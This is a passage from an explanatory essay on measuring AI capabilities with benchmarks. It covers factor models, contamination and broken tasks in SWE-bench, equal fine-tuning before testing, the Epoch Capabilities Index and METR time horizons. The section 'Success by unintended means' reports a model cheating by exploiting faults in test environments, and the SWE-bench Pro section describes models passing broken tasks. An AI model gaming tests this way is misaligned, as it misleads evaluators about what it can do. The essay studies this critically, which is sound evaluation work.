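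Such stability is evidence against the explanation that copied recipes produce the factor, since the factor should then change when the analyst turns to AI models with different recipes. But Thomson's model also predicts a stable factor, because any large random selection of skills will correlate with the total. So does mutual help between abilities, if it occurs in each population. A stable factor is therefore evidence that something systematic causes the correlations, but it doesn't show that the cause is a single capability. *Measuring mental capacity* calls Thomson's and Spearman's models statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works.

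More detailed patterns in the scores could help decide between them. Van der Maas and colleagues report three objections that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's model. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although they should draw on few skills. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly, while tests of repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas Thomson's model predicts a more general loss.

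Evaluators could look for similar evidence in AI models, such as a very simple benchmark with a high loading on the general factor. But a task that seems simple to people may draw on a large share of an AI model's skills. Evaluators would need to estimate that share without using the loading. Otherwise, they could make Thomson's model fit any loading by assuming a suitable share. Tredoux makes the same complaint about the original theory, which never defines a test's complexity independently of its loading.

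So far, the AI studies only partly support the realist. A general factor appears in several of them, but the number and content of the narrower factors vary a great deal from study to study. Model size and training resources are also an obvious candidate for a common cause of the scores, and neither is a capability. Kearns observes that human populations have nothing comparable to the laws that relate an AI model's performance to its size. A realist could therefore be right that the scores have a common cause but wrong to call it general reasoning.

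### What each inference needs

A factor can summarize scores even if it corresponds to no capability. The evaluator needs accurate scores and has to check how much of their variance the factor leaves out. A statement such as "one factor explains 75% of the variance in these 10 benchmarks across these 156 AI models" would be just as true if Thomson's model were correct. It becomes misleading if the evaluator doesn't list the benchmarks and AI models.

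Predicting a missing score also requires no common capability. In the example with 10,000 skills, the score on benchmark C predicts 63% of the variance in the score on benchmark B. Shalizi points out that an analyst could make such predictions directly from the correlations, without factors. The new AI model does need to come from the same population as the others, and the analyst needs to check the predictions against scores not used to fit the equations. If developers stopped copying the two improvements together, the correlation of 0.6 would disappear and any prediction based on it would fail.

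To show that reasoning and comprehension are different kinds of capability, researchers have to justify the axes with something other than the scores, preferably before they see the results. They would then have to find the same factors in unrelated families of AI models and with new tasks in different formats. They would also have to show that clusters of similar models or differences in size do not explain the results equally well. If all of this succeeded, they would have good reason to say that AI models differ in two separate ways, but not yet to say what produces either capability.

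A claim about mechanisms needs evidence of what happens when someone changes an AI model. If a single capability lies behind all the benchmarks, improving it should raise every score. In Thomson's model, improving one skill out of 10,000 slightly raises the scores on the benchmarks that use it and leaves the rest unchanged. In the mutualism model with 16 abilities, raising the limit of one ability by 1 before development begins raises its final level by 1.14 and the final level of every other ability by 0.19. All three explanations can produce the same correlations between scores across finished AI models.

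## What happens to the measurement when AI models are trained for the test?

Developers change their AI models in response to benchmarks, so the relation between score and capability can shift even if the questions and the scoring rule stay the same. Suppose a model's score on a mathematics benchmark is usually close to the percentage of school textbook problems it can solve, so a model that scores 60% solves about 60% of them. Developers then train new models on thousands of problems in the benchmark's style. The new models score 80% on the benchmark but solve only 65% of the textbook problems. Anyone who relies on the old relation will overestimate the new models' textbook performance by about 15 points.

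When an AI model is trained for a test, its score can rise for several reasons. The model may have seen the test questions and their answers in training, which researchers call contamination. It may have practised the same type of task without seeing the actual questions. Or it may pass a question in a way the designers did not intend, such as by exploiting a fault in the scoring software. Evaluators need to distinguish these causes because the remedies differ, and because practice may improve the capability itself.

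### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Developers can search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrased questions get past searches for identical text, and that answers can also leak through datasets derived from a benchmark. Outside evaluators usually cannot see the training data, so they have to look for signs of a leak in the AI model's output.

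OpenAI looked for such signs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that it created in 2024 by having experts filter an older set. Each task asks an AI model to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and hidden tests check the changed code. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered of each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description.

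This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. A review of the tasks gives a better idea. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular name for a new function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and 5.1% had other faults.

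That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled when the project had introduced it. These 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the six-month gain, but OpenAI did not show that the gain came from them.

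Leaks and faulty tests make each other's effects on scores worse. Once AI models solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining differences between them come from the faulty ones, where remembering the fix helps a lot. In item response theory's terms, the faulty tasks might still discriminate well between models, but by their exposure to the benchmark rather than their ability.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review in which software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while a panel of engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that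 about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable as stated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description specified one space while the hidden test required two.

Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while tests that check too little raise them by letting incomplete ones pass. An AI model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, with incomplete fixes, by guessing the unstated requirements or from memory. Memory may have mattered less here, since OpenAI had found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro than in its predecessor. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark because of the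 faulty tasks. By then, companies had been using the scores to choose coding tools, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026).

### Practice on the type of task

Removing every leaked question would not make AI models equally prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe several ways developers bring training closer to the tests. Some add exercises with answers to the training text, and others choose their mix of training data by how well models trained on it score on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a deliberate version, in which software predicts how closely documents resemble benchmark examples and keeps the top tenth of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that training of this kind can distort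 comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as cheating.

They tested 56 base models, meaning AI models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, on MMLU, the multiple-choice examination, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. To compare newer models with older ones, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, cₑ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and ε is random error. N is 1 for AI models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computation. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

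The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, called fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. They also recreated the lead by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which then beat the other older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

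Leaked answers probably don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, evaluators normally compare the probabilities the AI model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. The questions were the same, so remembering them could hardly explain the change. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. The newer models had mostly become better at the multiple-choice format, which is a method effect.

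The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret. Practice on mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics, which would benefit people who use the model without training it further, even if an older model could have learned the same from that practice. Equal scores after equal practice do not show whether the 19 points reflected a broader mathematical capability. To find out, evaluators would have to test the newer models on mathematics unlike the practice problems.

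### Success by unintended means

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI model's time horizon is roughly how long a person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

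| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This measures what the AI model achieves within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model could achieve within them, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capabilities, a model that cheats may not be trying in the relevant sense. Discarding the attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a passing result by any means, which is a poor guide to programming skill but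 may interest someone who wants to know how good the model is at finding weaknesses in software.

All three estimates come from the same set of attempts, so the scores can't be used to tell which one is right. Someone has to decide what counts as exercising the capability, just as an examiner has to decide whether a mathematics exam allows calculators. The "edit_only" task raises the same question. OpenAI treated the model's memory of the project's history as a sign of contamination, but an employer who wants that project's code repaired might consider it useful knowledge.

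Evaluators can reduce the number of disputed attempts by repairing faulty tasks and stating the rules more clearly. METR believes the prompt and task wording affect how often AI models cheat. It considered none of its three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

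### Hardt's defence of rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks but argues that they can still support comparisons. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that rankings carry over surprisingly well. He therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, a benchmark can be useful without measuring a property, as long as its ranking of AI models also holds on other datasets.

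The historical evidence comes from the rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which programs scored lower but kept almost the same ranking. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, considered whether scores fell because developers had spent years adjusting their programs to the original test images. If so, the later programs, which had gone through more rounds of adjustment, should have lost more. The relation between the scores was roughly

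new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both in percentage points. A program that led another by 10 points on the old images therefore led by about 11 on the new ones. The best program fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. This is evidence that the progress was real and that the new images were slightly harder. The researchers could recover almost exactly the original accuracies by using only the easiest of the new images they had collected.

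Hardt also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But every design in that experiment learned from the same images. Developers of large language models train on different and often secret collections of text, so a weaker model can outrank a better one because it has had more practice for the test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 56 models equal practice, the models' rankings shifted by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved by 21 places.

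### Giving every AI model the same preparation

Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune all the AI models on the same examples before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

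Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Equal preparation raised the average tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then ranked a typical pair of AI models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

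The table of scores also became simpler. A table has rank one if a single number for each AI model and a single number for each benchmark are enough to reproduce it:

xᵢⱼ = gᵢbⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the score of AI model i on benchmark j, measured from that benchmark's average. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among the Qwen models alone. Zhang and colleagues call the result "essentially rank one". That is a little generous for the full set, where the second component still accounts for 7%, but much of what had looked like separate strengths was apparently unequal preparation.

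Fine-tuning might have produced the agreement artificially, for example by teaching every model the same answer format. To check this, the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted new text from 2025 before fine-tuning them. Among base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (0.78), so the order largely existed before fine-tuning. For models already trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

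The single component may mostly reflect the scale of training, since it rises with the computation used and the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. These models are also far smaller than the leading ones, whose developers often do not allow outsiders to fine-tune them easily. Another obstacle is that many newer benchmarks have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that does not need them and also makes the GSM8K and MathQA rankings agree much more closely.

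Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preparing all the models equally changes what the test measures. Scores after fine-tuning show a model's potential, which matters to a company that plans to adapt it. A company that wants to use the model as it is should look at the original scores. Equal preparation also would not remove the advantage of a model that had seen leaked answers, because the other models would still not have seen them.

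### What a ranking leaves unknown

The best AI model in a ranking may still be too unreliable for the job. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass, which can guide developers towards better models without certifying that any is ready for use. Koyejo also warns that the ImageNet result shows only that a ranking can stay the same on a new test set, and that training for a test or exploiting its faults can still change the order. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counted as failure, but that its estimate was more than twenty times higher under the most generous rule.

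An overall ranking may also be wrong for a particular user. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports that preferences between AI models were much clearer within a given language and type of task than in random groups of comparisons, which suggests that a single leaderboard hides real differences. Rankings that combine several benchmarks can also depend on which other models are included. For example, if A beats B on two benchmarks and B beats A on a third, A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A ranks higher. If two more models are added that do worse than both on the first two benchmarks but finish between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth place there and its average becomes 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B now ranks higher, although neither model's answers have changed.

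Even a ranking that holds across benchmarks is not enough to tell what the top AI models are better at. Zhang and colleagues found that, after models were prepared equally, benchmarks from different subjects agreed nearly as well as benchmarks from the same subject. This agreement serves Hardt's purpose, because a company can choose a model to adapt without finding a benchmark that closely matches its task. But it fails Campbell and Fiske's standard of discriminant validity, so a high rank on a mathematics benchmark is weak evidence of mathematical ability in particular.

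## Can a score say how much better one AI model is than another?

A ranking can show that one AI model is better than another, but claims about the pace of AI progress also depend on how much better it is. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The meaning of this five-point lead depends on what kind of scale the index is.

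### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like places in a race. The runner who comes second may be a tenth of a second or a minute behind the winner. We could relabel places 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 10 and 500 without losing any information, because the order would stay the same.

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. Calendar years are an example, since as much time passed between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so replacing every value x with mx + c (where m is positive) doesn't change how any two differences compare. But ratios of values are meaningless on such a scale, so the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. For example, a race time of 20 seconds is twice as long as one of 10 seconds, whatever unit we use.

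Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Concluding that Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable requires only an ordinal scale. Epoch AI places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but saying that the new 5-point lead is a quarter of the gap between those two models requires an interval scale. Saying that Claude Fable 5.2 is 3% more capable, because 174 is 3% more than 169, requires a ratio scale.

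Epoch AI does not claim that its index is a ratio scale, and calls single values meaningless by themselves. The percentage difference between two models' scores depends on the units. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the index, but 46% higher (2.65 against 1.81) in the original units of Ho and colleagues, who developed the method. Epoch AI does claim that the index is an interval scale, since it describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

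If one model answers 60 questions correctly on an ordinary benchmark and another answers 40, the first has one and a half times as many right answers, but this doesn't show that it is one and a half times as capable. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, calls it absurd to conclude from marks of 6/10 and 4/10 on a mathematics test that one person is 50% better at mathematics.

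### How Epoch AI calculates the index

Ho and colleagues wanted to compare AI models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. An old model may have scores only on benchmarks that are now too easy, and a new one only on harder benchmarks. If other models have been tested on both kinds, their scores can link the two. The original data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

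The measurement model is the two-parameter form of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of each item:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α, the benchmark's discrimination, is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. An AI model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The equation predicts that AI models at 169 and 174 would score 87% and 91% on WeirdML, and 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. A five-point lead on the index would hardly be visible on a benchmark that both AI models have nearly mastered.

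Before the calculation, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and known errors. According to its *Included benchmarks*, the score expected from random guessing becomes 0%, and the highest score possible despite the errors becomes 100%. On a test with four options per question and no known errors, a raw score of 62.5% therefore becomes 50%.

A computer then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, searching for values that closely reproduce the known scores. The scores don't determine the zero or the unit, because adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, while Epoch AI now fixes two AI models at 130 and 150. The zero and the unit are the only arbitrary choices in an interval scale, so the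 index would be an interval scale if no other equation could fit the scores equally well.

### The same scores with different gaps

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and AI models P, Q and R score 50%, 73% and 88% on it. Since σ(0) = 0.50, σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(2) = 0.88, their capabilities are 0, 1 and 2. Q is therefore as far ahead of P in capability as R is ahead of Q.

Now replace each capability with its exponential, K = eᶜ, and each difficulty with d = eᴰ. The equation becomes

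score = Kᵅ / (Kᵅ + dᵅ).

P, Q and R now have capabilities of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the difficulty is 1. The predicted scores are 1/2 = 50%, 2.72/3.72 = 73% and 7.39/8.39 = 88%, the same as before. But Q now leads P by 1.72, while R leads Q by 4.67. More testing could not show which set of gaps is right, because the two equations predict the same score for every AI model on every benchmark.

Both scales describe the same odds of a right answer, which are 1 to 1 for P, 2.72 to 1 for Q and 7.39 to 1 for R. An AI model moves up one unit on the original scale each time its odds are multiplied by 2.72, and one unit on the exponential scale each time its odds rise by 1. The original scale is convenient because it uses a simple difference, C − D, but that doesn't show that the gap in capability between P and Q is the same as the gap between Q and R.

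The choice of scale greatly affects how the latest scores compare. On the index, Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On an exponential scale where capability doubles with every five points of the index, the same lead would be about 15 times as large as that gap, and Claude Fable 5.2 would be twice as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Both scales fit every benchmark score equally well.

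The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864, where 1 is a perfect fit). With the straight line, Q's lead over P would be about one and a half times R's lead over Q.

Data can sometimes help to choose between curves. Lewis mentions that chess ratings switched to the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the earlier curve had predicted. For benchmarks, scores near 0% and 100% would be the informative ones, but they are too noisy to show which curve is right. Using them also requires assuming that all benchmarks share one shape of curve, and Lewis doubts that tests of such different things would.

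Lewis found that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the plain ranking of AI models, so a graph of ranks over time looks much like a graph of the index. This suggests that the choice of curve has little effect on the overall picture, but it doesn't make the gaps between scores more trustworthy. If a company split one upgrade into a hundred small releases, its best AI model would climb a hundred places but be no more capable than if the company had released the upgrade all at once.

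### Time horizons

METR's time horizon seems to avoid the problem because its unit is human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the time horizon of the leading AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

To calculate it, METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the equation

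p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. An AI model with a time horizon of four hours would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

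This is again a curve from item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty from how long the tasks take humans, not from the AI models' answers, and the slope varies by AI model instead of by task.

Calling log h the capability gives Epoch AI's equation with C = log h, while calling h itself the capability gives the exponential version. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. Measured in minutes, the increase of 426 between these two releases is larger than all the progress from zero to Claude Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the increase is 1.3, compared with about 12.5 for the progress from three seconds, a plausible figure for GPT-2 in 2019, to 293 minutes.

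Minutes form a ratio scale, so it is clear what it means for one time horizon to be twice another. It is less clear whether the AI model with the longer horizon is twice as capable. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables may take many times as long over a sum as an adult, and the adult may need weeks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly. We would hesitate to say that their mathematical abilities differ by the same factors. If Lewis is right, steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

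Someone who cares about economic value might still prefer hours, because employers pay for labour by the hour. But METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate. An AI model that needs human help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes a person longer to fix.

Equal steps in log time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI models either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with log time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The analysis also uses item response theory,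 so the exact sizes of these steps depend on the curve that theory assumes. But the flat stretch would remain on the exponential scale, because tasks that are equally difficult on one scale are equally difficult on the other.

### How far the checks reach

METR does not treat the time horizon as a general measure of capability, and expects time horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. METR puts more weight on the long-run trend than on the figure for any one AI model. The first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

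When METR (2026) fitted other curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, the 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% time horizon by a factor of 2. METR also altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved on its real results, yet the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, and without them it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The method can therefore give a lower time horizon to an AI model that does better, so even the order of closely matched AI models is uncertain.

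METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of curve. Its set contains few long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* takes such differences into account and argues that the data fit several patterns of growth.

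When Ho and colleagues checked their scale by leaving out random benchmarks, the estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the 0.55 they had found with all the benchmarks. They also found that a model's capability, C, predicted the logarithm of its METR time horizon, log h, well (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This agreement lets us translate one scale into the other, but we can't tell from it whether C or its exponential has the right gaps between models, because the two measures would agree just as closely if we took the exponential of both C and log h.

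A check against people's impressions went less well. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had been less impressed by GPT-5. They suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the progress less noticeable, or that the estimates for old AI models are poor because those models have few scores. Lewis argues that the sizes of these steps come from the measurement model's assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

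### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Claiming that progress is accelerating requires comparing gaps between scores. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best AI models rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. This is only suggestive evidence, because their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The doubling time of time horizons may also have shortened from seven months to four during 2024, which seems to support an acceleration. The obvious explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

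Lewis suggests that new benchmarks explain part of it. Many of the benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. These benchmarks also have slopes that are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The index may therefore have shifted somewhat towards measuring these abilities at about the same time as AI models improved at them.

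METR's tasks could produce a similar effect. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions, while most of the others have many steps. If an AI model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 67%. Lewis finds that the trend in METR's scores becomes steeper at about the point where the best AI models had mastered the short tasks and further progress depended on the long ones. If this effect explains the steeper trend, the index and the time horizon agree partly because their tests changed in the same way.

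This explanation has to account for how abruptly the trend changed. Replacing C with its exponential can make a steady trend look like a gradual acceleration, but it can't create or remove a sudden bend. The best AI models just before and just after a bend are at nearly the same point on the scale, so a smooth change of scale stretches both parts of the trend by the same factor. Only a scale that itself bends suddenly could create or remove one, and a switch from one kind of test to another might cause that. The data are too scattered to show clearly whether the real change was sudden.

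Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Steeper slopes alone do not inflate the index, because the equation includes a slope for each benchmark. The same pattern would appear if the new benchmarks separated AI models better and progress really had sped up. WeirdML on its own shows no acceleration, which fits Lewis's account, but it is only one benchmark. A better test would give AI models from before and after 2024 the same benchmarks, half of them requiring many steps of reasoning and half not. If only the benchmarks requiring many steps showed an acceleration, progress would have sped up in reasoning, and calling this an acceleration in general capability would be misleading.

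### Does capability come in amounts?

All these scales assume that capability is a quantity. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometrics assumes this about mental attributes without testing it. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, which we can check by laying two rods end to end. Nobody can combine the reasoning abilities of two AI models in this way. A good fit to an S-shaped curve is only weak evidence that capability is a quantity, because fitting the curve gives every AI model a number on a continuous scale whether or not a corresponding quantity exists.

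In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test whether an attribute is a quantity without joining objects together. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors, such as an AI model's ability and a question's difficulty, together determine a result. It uses only the order of the results. In this invented example, three AI models attempt three questions many times.

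| | Question X | Question Y | Question Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI model A** | 70% | 60% | 52% |
| **AI model B** | 55% | 53% | 50% |
| **AI model C** | 54% | 45% | 40% |

In the table, A does better than B on every question, B does better than C, and all three score highest on X and lowest on Z. Even so, no choice of abilities and difficulties can produce these scores if the chance of success rises with ability minus difficulty. Let a, b and c be the abilities and x, y and z the difficulties. A does better on Y than B does on X (60% against 55%), so a − y > b − x. B does better on Z than C does on Y (50% against 45%), so b − z > c − y. Adding the two inequalities gives a − z > c − x, so A should do better on Z than C does on X. But A scores 52% on Z and C scores 54% on X. Changing the curve that relates ability minus difficulty to the chance of success doesn't help, because the argument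 uses only the order of the percentages.

Such tests answer part of Michell's objection, because the assumption that capability is a quantity could fail them. If an AI model's results fail the tests, evaluators can use Mokken scaling instead. This method assumes only that more capable AI models do better on every question and, in its stricter form, that the questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. The results in the table meet both conditions. Mokken scaling would rank A, B and C but would not show how far apart they are.

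The Rasch model, the one-parameter form of item response theory, makes much stronger assumptions. It gives all items the same slope, so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every item. The gap in ability between two AI models therefore does not depend on which items they take. Supporters regard the Rasch model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance, and argue that a test that fits it measures ability on an interval scale.

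The Epoch Capabilities Index does not meet this standard, because its benchmarks have different slopes. A five-point increase in an AI model's score multiplies its odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. As a result, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 but easier for one at 150. Capability could still be a quantity, because a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions will have a gentle slope even if every question fits the Rasch model. Testing whether it is one would require answers to individual questions.

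Evaluators could try to build a set of questions with equal slopes. But if they keep only the questions that fit, the final set will fit well partly because of that selection, and they would need to confirm the fit with new AI models and new questions. Michell also points out that, oddly, the Rasch model can't measure distances between AI models if the questions are perfectly precise. If all models above a certain ability always solved each question and all others always failed it, the results would show only the models' order. Lewis replies that such questions may not be better measures, because a success rate of 70% carries more information than a plain pass. This argument holds only if the variation between attempts reflects ability and not some unrelated source of error.

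Even a perfect fit would leave open the choice between C and its exponential. It would show that Q's lead over P and R's lead over Q are equal in one respect, because the same increase in difficulty cancels out either lead. The two leads are equal differences on C and equal ratios on its exponential. Either scale would still measure success at answering these questions. Lewis argues that we would not know how that success relates to being good at mathematics, beyond a rough agreement in how the two order the models.

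People can often ask a more specific question than how much better a new AI model is. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones and comparing samples of different models' work side by side.

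## Can accurate prediction take the place of a theory?

A company that wants an AI model to answer its customers' emails needs to know how many the model will answer well. If benchmark scores predict that, the company can use them without settling what the capability is. On this pragmatic view, evaluators should focus more on what a benchmark predicts than on what it measures.

### Criterion validity and incremental validity

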